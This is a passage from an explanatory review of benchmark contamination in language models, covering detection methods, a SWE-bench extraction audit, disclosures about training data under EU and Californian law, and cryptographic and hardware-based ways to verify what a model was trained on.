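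A stronger method compares the model with many reference models trained for the purpose. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests this method on models of up to 1 billion parameters. The method did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider would need the developer's training recipe and a comparable budget to do the same for a large closed model.

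Combining many texts helps more. According to *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024), membership inference works on language models, but only with evidence from multiple documents. For a rough calculation, suppose the scores of training texts and unseen texts follow normal curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.558 then means their averages differ by about 0.21 standard deviations. With *n* texts in each group, the standard error of that difference is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so the difference reaches twice its standard error at about 190 texts per group. For plain loss, with an AUC of 0.513, this takes about 3,800 texts per group. MMLU is large enough for either method, while GPQA-Diamond, with 198 questions, is borderline even for the better one.

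The calculation assumes that the auditor has a set of questions that differ from the benchmark's only in that the model has not seen them. Such a set is very hard to find for an existing closed model.

### Why a low loss cannot prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the problem goes deeper than weak methods. They have in mind an author who wants to convince a judge that a company trained on a particular text:

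1. The judge should accept a positive result only if the method rarely accuses a developer who did not train on the text.
2. This false-positive rate is a probability over models. To measure it, someone would have to train comparable models without the text and count how often the method still gives a positive result.
3. Outsiders cannot do this, because they know neither the rest of the training data nor the exact procedure, and training even one large model costs too much.
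4. They therefore estimate the rate by running the method on other texts that the model has not seen, which measures something else.

The two rates can differ widely. Suppose clean models give the suspect question a low loss half the time, by chance in training, but always give other unseen questions a high loss. An auditor who checks the other questions will report a false positive rate of 0%, although the true rate for the suspect question is 50%.

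Choosing the comparison texts more carefully solves only some of the problems. Texts written after the model's cut-off date cover different topics than earlier texts. Texts from just before and just after that date are more alike, but the developer may have collected the source much earlier, and some developers train on material from after their official cut-off.

Even a comparison with unpublished drafts that the author could equally well have published can mislead, because publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model may have learned from their writing. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list that also contains "Leo Osborne". A model trained on the web but on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because so many other pages discuss him.

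"Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data" describes three kinds of evidence as sound. The first is a canary, a meaningless string that a publisher picks at random from *N* possibilities and hides in a text before releasing it. If the model never trained on the canary, the chance that it ranks among the *k* most predictable of those strings is at most *k*/*N*. A rank in the top 10 of 1,000 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and calculating this doesn't require training another model. The second is a watermark, which slightly biases the choice of words throughout a text and works on a similar principle. The third is extraction, in which the model reproduces a long passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

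The ordering test meets the same standard if the benchmark's creators shuffled the questions, because the published order is then a random choice from a known set of possible orders.

The argument is convincing for a court case, but an evaluator deciding how far to trust a score can act on weaker evidence. The Harry Potter objection also matters less for benchmarks, because learning a test question from pages that quote it can inflate a model's score even if the developer never trained on the benchmark itself. Differences between the suspected questions and the comparison group are a problem in both settings.

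### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoDeC, a method that needs no separate comparison group because it compares a model with itself. CoDeC measures how predictable each benchmark item is to the model, first alone and then preceded by another item from the same benchmark. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra item usually helps by showing the format and subject. If the model has trained on the benchmark, the extra item adds little and can disturb memorised sequences. The score is the percentage of items that become less predictable when the extra item is added.

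The team, mostly at Nvidia, tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data, including some from the Pythia, OLMo and Nemotron families. CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for plain loss. These figures are for whole datasets, so they can't be compared with the results for single texts above.

A single benchmark's score is harder to interpret. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, either because the model had trained on closely related data or because the items were too varied for one to help with another. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark. A score of 55% is suspicious if similar models score 15%, but not if they also score about 55%.

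CoDeC seems to detect familiarity with a kind of text more than memory of particular items. After a model was fine-tuned on part of MMLU, the MMLU questions it had not trained on also got high contamination scores. In OLMo 7B, the scores for training datasets rose sharply within about the first 2% of training, before the model had processed most of its data. Many developers deliberately train on a benchmark's training split, so their models could get high scores for the benchmark even if they never trained on its test split.

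The validation also provides little evidence about small leaks. Many of the "seen" datasets were large sections of a training corpus, such as the Pile's scientific papers, while the "unseen" ones were newer and included many benchmarks. The team's fine-tuning experiments avoid that mismatch by comparing the same dataset before and after training, and scores rose above 90% every time. But those experiments used heavy exposure, and a few hundred questions that appear once in pretraining are much harder to detect.

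The team applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models. Most scored far below the 80% threshold on common benchmarks, though a few came close to it or stood out from other models.

More access to a model does not necessarily solve the problem. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, examined a method that requires a model's internal activations, so it cannot be used on closed models. The method trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell test items suspected of contamination from clean reference items by the activations they produce. The hope is that text the model was trained on leaves a recognisable trace in those activations.

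A probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and style, so Braun added a correction. It splits the reference items into two groups that differ in surface features, measures how well a probe separates them at each layer of the model, and subtracts that pattern from the main result. In simulations, the corrected method kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

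The method found no contamination in real models, even in checkpoints whose developers had deliberately added test data. One result initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for noise in the estimated correction. An earlier probe had done little better on deliberately contaminated models, with AUCs of 54.0% after one copy of the test data and 51.9% after two. It is still unknown whether models have an internal signal of familiarity that a simple probe can detect.

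### Getting a model to reproduce the answers

If a service returns only text, an auditor can try to make the model reproduce material it could not have guessed. The partial-question test that revealed Qwen2.5's memorization of MATH-500 needs only text output. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt to do this with three closed models.

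SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the developers fixed it, and hidden tests check the model's changes. The reference answer is the developers' own fix. Nearly all of this material was on the web before the benchmark existed.

For every task, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, tests and reference fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, could change its approach after each reply, and could write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples chosen for publication.

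All three models reproduced details of some tasks. OpenAI published one example for each, and they are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received the benchmark's name and a task ID. It wrote out the exact changes to Django, a web framework, with the new pattern for valid usernames and the correct line numbers. The prompt contained nothing from which it could have worked these out.
- GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of a sentence from the description. It named the right file and method and wrote the two new lines of code. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the lines too early in the method, before the code that looks for a username under another name. The hint had also given away much of the idea.
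- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, almost perfectly. The fix deleted those lines, so they belong to the old code, which a model receives anyway when it takes the test. This is good evidence that the model trained on Astropy's code, but recalling these lines would hardly help it with the task.

None of the examples shows how the material got into the training data. A task ID contains the number of the original pull request, the GitHub page where someone proposed the change, so even Gemini's answer could come from the project's history, the benchmark's file or a copy of either. In another task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django's release notes, which a model could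 acquire even if its developer kept the benchmark's files out of the training data.

The audit also does not show how contaminated each model was, because OpenAI does not report how many tasks each one recalled. Running the same questioning on fixes written after the models' training would be a useful control, since it would show how often a model can reach a convincing answer in 15 turns by inference alone. SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, provides a partial control. The procedure found much rarer and weaker cases there, and no model produced a complete fix.

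Better evidence that the leak affected scores comes from tasks with faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). One test, for example, imports a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score had reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considers almost impossible. To pass such a task, a model must either guess the missing detail or have learned it elsewhere.

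A model that fails to reproduce a test may still have benefited from it. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small open-weight models on English training data, with or without Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions. They then tested the models on MMLU in English.

| Model | Without translated test questions | With all of them | Gain |
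|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 11.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 9.9 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 2.8 points |

Two detection methods mostly missed the contamination. A recent variant of Min-K% did no better than chance on MMLU for any of the models. A text-only test reordered the answer options, hid a wrong one and checked whether the model's reply pointed to the hidden option's original position. Only Llama showed a clear signal, giving that position in up to 64.5% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

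The models trained on translated questions were also trained on more multiple-choice questions overall, so the leak may not explain the whole gain. Arabic translations of other exam questions would have been a better control. The result is still relevant to real leaks, since the Soofi S team had translated some of its GPQA questions into German.

### Comparing scores on old and new questions

An auditor who can see only a model's scores can compare its score on a public benchmark with its score on new questions of the same kind. The best-known example is GSM1k, about 1,000 school mathematics problems that researchers commissioned to match GSM8K in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solve them. A model that has learned mathematics should do about equally well on both.

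Some models did worse on the new problems, though the leading developers' models showed little or no drop. Braun reports a largest drop of 8 points, while Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report 13% in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. The figures may come from different versions of the original study. At an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error of the difference between the two tests is about 1.7 points, so chance could easily explain a drop of 2 points but could hardly explain one of 8.

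This comparison works on any model that answers questions, and it measures inflation directly instead of looking for traces of training. It is less good at identifying the cause. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, as expected if they had memorised it, but this relationship accounted for only about 36% of the variation in the models' rankings. Heavy training on GSM8K-style problems could also produce a drop, as could new problems that are slightly harder in some unmeasured way.

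A small drop in score from an old test to a new one is also weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. The contaminated Gaperon model improved on a healthcare test that its developers had kept out of training. If contamination raises scores on both tests, the drop between them understates its effect.

### Fresh and private tests as a substitute for provenance

Evaluators can test a model on questions it could not have trained on, instead of finding out what it trained on. They can write new questions after the model's release or keep old ones secret. Both approaches work on closed models without the developer's help, which makes them the most practical option for many evaluators.

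New questions lose this protection once later models can train on them, so evaluators have to keep replacing them. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that this takes a lot of work and removes the stable baseline needed to track progress. If one model scores 60% on the spring questions and another scores 65% on the autumn ones, the second model may be better or its questions may be easier. Evaluators could find out by running both models on both sets, unless the provider has withdrawn the older model.

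A private benchmark can keep the same questions for longer, but testing a closed model still exposes them to the model's provider. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes results harder for others to verify.

The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests that serious flaws can go uncorrected when outsiders can't check a benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks from which OpenAI chose the final 500, but dozens of serious flaws still got through. Because the tasks were public, anyone could have found and reported them. In a private benchmark, only the owner and its reviewers can, and a faulty question may cause correct answers to be marked wrong for years. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that the field needs more privately written tests. It cites GDPval, whose tasks come from professionals and whose graders are trained reviewers, and admits that this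 takes a lot of resources.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, raise another doubt about private benchmarks. They studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer tell the best models apart, in 60 language-model benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ with the standard error of that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

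An index near 1 means the top five models are practically tied. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, with an index of at least 0.7. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated.

This is weak evidence about private benchmarks, since only 4 of the 60 were private. If just one changed status, their saturation rate would move by 25 percentage points. The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. For a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is 0.96 by their method and 0.44 with the usual standard error. When they tried the usual version,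 the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks remained in the same category.

Saturation is also different from contamination. The top models may tie on a private test because they have all become good at the task, in which case the test has worked as intended. The study gives good reason to doubt that secrecy keeps a benchmark useful for long, but it does not show that secrecy fails to prevent leaks.

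Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a way to publish a benchmark without revealing its questions. A model computes internal values from a question and uses them to write the answer. The benchmark's creators would release those values for one or a few widely used models and keep the text secret. Anyone testing a different model would first have to translate the values into a form it can use. Developers could then test their models on the questions but could not train on them in the usual way. The developer of a closed model would have to run the test, because outsiders cannot insert internal values. An obvious way around the protection is to instruct the model to repeat the question, which it can probably do if it can answer the question from these values.

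Braun proposes a simpler method, in which creators withhold a random part of every benchmark and publish the rest. Outsiders can still check the published questions, and the withheld ones provide the matched comparison group that most benchmarks lack. With 500 questions in each part and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so the comparison would reveal inflation of roughly 6 points or more. Braun also recommends adding a canary string to every benchmark. BIG-bench has one, but ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU do not.

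With GSM1k, there is doubt about whether the old and new questions are equally hard. Random selection removes that doubt, but it does not help with leaks that raise scores on both halves equally, as in Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment.

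## What closed developers disclose, and how it could be verified

New and private tests help evaluators test models without a record of the training data. The developer of a closed model has that record and could search it for a benchmark in a few days. Most such developers publish only a few sentences about their data, and outsiders can check very little of what they write.

### Statements about decontamination

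Spiesberger and colleagues collected what nine model releases disclosed about removing test questions from training data. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Disclosed method | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact matches, matching substrings and shared runs of 20 tokens | Try a similar filter on public text |
| GPT-4 | Matching substrings | Try a similar filter on public text |
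| Gemini 2.5 | Shared runs, plus a search by meaning with no details | Very little |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Shared runs of 10 | Try the filter, and test the public weights for memorisation |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Shared runs of 13 | Try the filter, and test the public weights for memorisation |

Newer releases from the same developers either don't mention decontamination or cite older documents, so readers can't tell whether the developers still use the old method.

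Outsiders can measure how well a filter works if the developer describes it. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with Olmo 3's data and found that the published methods miss nearly all semantic duplicates. But outsiders cannot use the description to check whether the developer ran the filter on all of its data, which benchmarks it searched for, or how much it removed. The K2-Horizon team published all of this, including a count of matches for each benchmark. A closed developer could do the same without releasing any training text.

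Qwen2.5-Math shows why the missing details matter. Alibaba reported a filter based on 13-gram overlap, but Wu and colleagues found that the model had memorised much of MATH-500. Alibaba may not have applied the filter to the earlier pretraining data, or the filter may have missed copies with different formatting. Both explanations are consistent with the published description, and only Alibaba can find out which is right.

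Developers' statements about sources are even less specific. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the 2025 launches of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models, which each came with only a brief description of the training data. OpenAI has since published a summary to comply with Californian law. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the summary covers OpenAI's systems together and lists broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Website owners can check their server logs for a developer's crawler, but a category like "synthetic data" doesn't let anyone outside the company find out which model wrote the text or whether that model had memorised a benchmark.

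### Cursor's code in Grok 4.5

One closed model, Grok 4.5, came with a specific disclosure of contamination. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and released it in July 2026. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its own codebase had accidentally entered the training data. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's own coding benchmark. Cursor left the benchmark out of its results chart, said it had removed the snapshot from the data for future models, and began a larger update of the benchmark.

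A caption on an early version of Cursor's product page lists CursorBench among the results shown for Grok 4.5, so the company may have planned to publish the score and changed its mind late.

Cursor described the exact impact as unclear. It depends partly on the snapshot's date. If the snapshot is older than the benchmark's tasks, it probably contains the code that the model has to change but not the solutions. Familiarity with that code may help the model only a little. If the snapshot is newer, it could also contain the solutions. Cursor could reduce the uncertainty by comparing Grok 4.5's results on tasks whose solutions are in the snapshot with its results on the other tasks.

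This voluntary disclosure was useful because it warned readers about a particular benchmark before they could rely on the score. Outsiders had almost no chance of discovering the leak because the codebase is private. Cursor was unusually well placed to notice it because it owned both the code and the benchmark and had helped train the model. Most benchmark creators have no access to a developer's training data.

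The disclosure also did Cursor relatively little harm, since the company could still show results on SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench multilingual. It did not report whether anyone had searched the training data for those benchmarks. The data included trillions of tokens of Cursor users' interactions with codebases and software tools, which could well include work on the public projects from which some programming benchmarks take their tasks. SpaceXAI did not provide this information either, since it released no model card with Grok 4.5, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*.

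Cursor now reports a score of 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1 for a later model, Grok 4.7. Readers have to trust that the snapshot is gone from the training data and that no traces of it reached Grok 4.7 through Grok 4.5. The second is a realistic concern because Cursor describes using its previous model to help build the next one.

### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses each year how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern how developers acquire and process data and what the data contain. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

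Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. A new indicator covers whether the developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and its capability tests. Wan and colleagues found that no company, including IBM, did this adequately.

The 2025 edition assessed a different group of companies, including several newcomers with low scores, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the team also made several indicators harder to satisfy. The 17-point fall in the average therefore does not mean that companies withdrew that much information, though Wan and colleagues did find cases of companies no longer disclosing things they had previously disclosed. They also found that companies that publish weights are not necessarily open in other respects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of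 open models, averaged only 30.

A high score on the data indicators would not rule out contamination. For public, licensed and synthetic data, the index requires disclosure of the five largest sources of each kind. QA-base, the source of the GPQA contamination in Soofi S, was far too small to be among the top five. Companies also get credit for their disclosures without verification. Every company failed the overlap indicator, which is the most relevant one for readers of benchmark scores.

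### The European Union's public summaries

Wan and colleagues doubt that market forces will improve matters, and suggest that governments consider intervening. The European Union already has. Article 53 of its AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the training content, including providers of open models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the dates:

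- For new models, the duty began on 2 August 2025.
- The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act did not delay this duty, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

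Compliance has been patchy. By about July 2026, Maynard, who maintains a dataset of the summaries, had found summaries for eleven models from seven providers. They covered GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro but no models from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. xAI later published one for Grok 4.5. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and could not find 20 others that it considered mandatory. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists the summary for Claude Opus 4.6 as missing. Summaries that the lab could not find may still exist, but providers are supposed to publish them visibly on their websites.

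Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a framework for judging developers' public summaries of their training content. A Tech Policy Press article about that research, *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reported that the open source community had done better than the large companies.

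Providers have to use a standard form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). Several of its entries are relevant to contamination:

- The provider names each large public dataset. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type (text, for example) used in training. A general description is enough for the rest.
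- For web pages that the provider crawled itself, it lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- The provider states whether it trained on users' conversations with its models.
- If it trained on text from other models, it names those that are on the market and links to their summaries. It describes any others, including its own unreleased models.
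- It gives the month in which it last collected data, and states whether training continues on newer data.

The training-data cutoff may be the most useful of these disclosures to an evaluator, because questions written after that month cannot be in the data if the date is right. Owners of private benchmarks can learn from the entry on conversations whether questions typed into the provider's chatbot could be used to train a later model.

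The template has no entry for decontamination. It covers data processing only in connection with copyright and illegal content, although providers can add more voluntarily. Providers report total size only coarsely, by picking one of three ranges. Maynard found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with three billion parameters were all in the top range, above 10 trillion tokens of text.

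These limits are deliberate. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists scientific research among the purposes of the summary, but the summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights without exposing trade secrets. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether a model was trained on particular content, so even a fully enforced summary remains largely the provider's own account.

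### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Popular AI lists the twelve topics that developers must address, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning or processing and its purpose, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

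xAI has challenged the law in federal court. The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and to give away trade secrets. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could show rivals which data to collect. The state replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

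In March 2026, the district court refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. The judge considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, which gets less protection. He wrote that the law gives the public information for choosing between companies' models, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He also criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and the constitutional questions are still open.

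In the appeal, two AI policy organisations and a group of researchers filed a brief supporting the law, in which they argue that undisclosed training data can conceal benchmark contamination (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises the brief). They are right, but a high-level summary of the data would rarely reveal contamination.

### Would either law have revealed a leak?

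We can reasonably test both laws against the leaks described so far. In the table, we assume that each developer had to publish a summary and did so honestly, with no more detail than necessary.

| Leak | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA questions in Soofi S | No | Probably not |
| Olympiad problems in K2-Think | Possibly, through the name of a dataset | Possibly, if the developer named its datasets |
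| Cursor's code in Grok 4.5 | Probably not | Perhaps Cursor's name as a source |
| A teacher that had memorised a test | The teacher's name, in some cases | Only that the developer used synthetic data |

Soofi S was trained on about 26.6 trillion tokens in its two main stages. If nearly all of that counts as public data, a dataset needs about 800 billion tokens to pass the 3% threshold, and QA-base had roughly 3 billion. The team made QA-base by paraphrasing public benchmarks with a language model, so it would probably belong under synthetic data, where the team would only have to name that model.

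No ordinary benchmark could pass the threshold for a large model. A test with 10,000 questions of 200 tokens each has 2 million tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens, or 150,000 times as many.

K2-Think is a more hopeful case because it was a further-trained version of Qwen2.5. When a company modifies an existing model enough to count as the provider of a new one, its summary covers only the data used for the modification. K2-Think's developers added two datasets, so the larger must have made up at least half of the total. The larger was presumably AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, because its worked solutions are long. A reader who saw its name in the summary could have searched the dataset and found the Omni-MATH problems. Guru, the other dataset with leaked problems, consists mostly of short questions and might have stayed below 3%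 of the total.

Cursor's codebase was private. A general description is enough for private datasets that are not publicly known, and providers give even less detail for commercially licensed data. A provider could accurately describe the codebase as "source code from a partner" without disclosing anything about CursorBench.

The EU's rules are better on teacher models. A developer that distils from Qwen3 has to name it, so a reader can ask whether Qwen3 had memorised the benchmark. But the rules leave a large gap, because a provider that takes synthetic text from a public dataset reports it as a public dataset and doesn't have to name the model that wrote it. A company that trained on one of Nvidia's Nemotron collections could therefore leave out DeepSeek-R1, which wrote many of the answers. The rules also exempt models that only clean or enrich data. That makes sense for Phi-4's removal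 of menus from web pages, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers heavy rewriting.

If a developer names the teacher model, the reader can only consult that model's own training-data summary, which has the same limits. The Californian law doesn't require developers to name the teacher.

Two additions to the EU template would help more than a longer list of sources. Providers could state which benchmarks they searched for, at which stages and with what method, and how many matches they found and removed. This would reveal little about a valuable data recipe, so the trade-secret objection is weak here. The accuracy of these disclosures would still depend on the provider's honesty and competence, and the Soofi team's mistake was one of competence.

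### Confidential searches

A developer that will not publish its training data could let an outside auditor search it under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would bring a list of benchmarks, run the same searches researchers run on open data, and publish only the results. Such an audit could have caught the GPQA questions in Soofi S if the auditor had searched by meaning as well as wording.

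The cost is manageable for a large company, since Xu and colleagues indexed tens of terabytes on a single server. To save time, the auditor could start with the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning datasets, which are smaller and in which leaks matter most.

A confidential search shows only whether the files the auditor received contain matches. The developer could forget a dataset, hand over a cleaned copy or leave out the prompts used in reinforcement learning. The auditor also needs the test questions. For example, nobody without access to Cursor's private code could have found it in Grok 4.5's training data. Owners of private benchmarks would have to trust the auditor too, and the search would have to run where the developer could not copy their questions.

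### Committing to the data with hashes

Cryptographic hashes can stop a developer from changing its training files undetected before an audit. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single character changes the code completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. The developer publishes a code for its training data before training begins. Months later, an auditor recomputes the code from the files and checks that it matches the published one.

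A Merkle tree makes this practical for a large corpus:

1. The developer hashes every document.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root, and publishes the root.

The developer can prove that a particular document belongs to the corpus, without revealing the others, by disclosing that document and the neighbouring hash at each level. With a billion documents there are about 30 levels, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total about one kilobyte.

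Building the tree takes little more than one pass through the data, which is trivial next to the computation needed for training. A published root shows that the data have not changed since the root was published, but it does not show that the model was trained on them, or on nothing else. An auditor looking for leaked questions still has to search the text, because adding a space to a copy of a question gives it an unrelated hash.

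Timing also matters, because a developer that publishes the root after training can remove embarrassing files first. If it publishes the root before training, it needs further commitments for data it creates during training, such as new synthetic text and reinforcement-learning problems.

### Replaying part of the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed proof of training data, a method for verifying which data a model was trained on. The developer gives a verifier a log of the training run, containing the data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier then checks whether the logged run could have produced the final weights.

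The most direct check is to repeat part of the training run. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the log lists for the next stretch, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A large difference means the log is wrong. The developer also has to commit to the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other random choices, so that it cannot start from weights it has already trained in secret.

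Another check takes less compute because it needs no training. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts that text better, as Liu and colleagues also saw in Amber. If the log lists a document just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should show this effect. If it doesn't, the developer may have listed data that it never used. This check cannot reveal an unlisted document, because the verifier would not know which text to test.

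The cost of replaying depends on how much the verifier repeats. Suppose that a run has 1,000 equal stretches and the verifier picks 20 at random, for about 2% of the original computing cost. The chance of picking at least one falsified stretch depends on how many there are:

| Falsified stretches | Chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 88% |

A verifier who reruns a falsified stretch of training may still miss the falsification. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order, so two runs on the same data can give slightly different results, and the verifier has to accept small differences. A developer could hide a few test questions within that margin. If a batch has 4,000 examples and 0.05% of them come from a contaminated dataset, only two are suspect, and replacing them in the log might change the result by less than the ordinary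 noise. Verifiers could detect such a small change if the software and hardware gave exactly the same result every time, but this can slow training and is hard to arrange across thousands of processors.

Replay is therefore good evidence against large omissions, such as a whole undisclosed stage of training, but weak evidence against a small leak that someone deliberately hides. If questions leaked by accident, an honest developer's log contains them, and the auditor can find them by searching it.

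The developer also has to keep large records, including the optimizer states, which Amber's developers forgot to save. Storing 1,000 checkpoints of the largest K2-Horizon model would take about 758 terabytes for the weights alone. And the verifier sees the data, code and weights, which are a closed developer's most valuable secrets.

### Training on hardware that signs a record

Secure hardware could reduce the need to reveal those secrets. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that hides its memory from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a statement signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. For a training run, the attestation could confirm that a particular program read particular data and produced particular weights, each identified by its hash. A verifier would check the signature without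 repeating the training.

*Atlas* (2025), a framework from researchers at Intel, applies this idea to the whole process of building a model. It combines trusted hardware with tamper-evident logs to record which data and software went into each step, and the team tried a prototype on two example pipelines. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses the same kind of hardware for testing. The model and the benchmark both go into the protected environment, so an auditor could test a closed model on a private benchmark without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions.

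Attestation could also make a confidential search more trustworthy. The developer would run the auditor's search program inside the protected environment, on the same hashed files that the training program used. The public would learn the number of matches and know that the count came from the real training data, while the auditor would see only the text included in the program's output.

Verification takes little computation, but the developer has to plan for it before training starts. Every processor that handles the data must have the required hardware features, and encrypting the traffic between processors can slow a large run. Anyone relying on the result also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection, as researchers have done with several earlier designs. The prototypes are far smaller than a training run on tens of thousands of processors.

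An attestation covers only the steps that took place inside the protected environment. If a developer starts from existing weights, the record confirms which weights were used but not what they had been trained on. Likewise, a teacher model's output can have a valid hash and still pass along a test that the teacher memorised. Ruling that out would require an attested record for the teacher and for every model that generated its training data.
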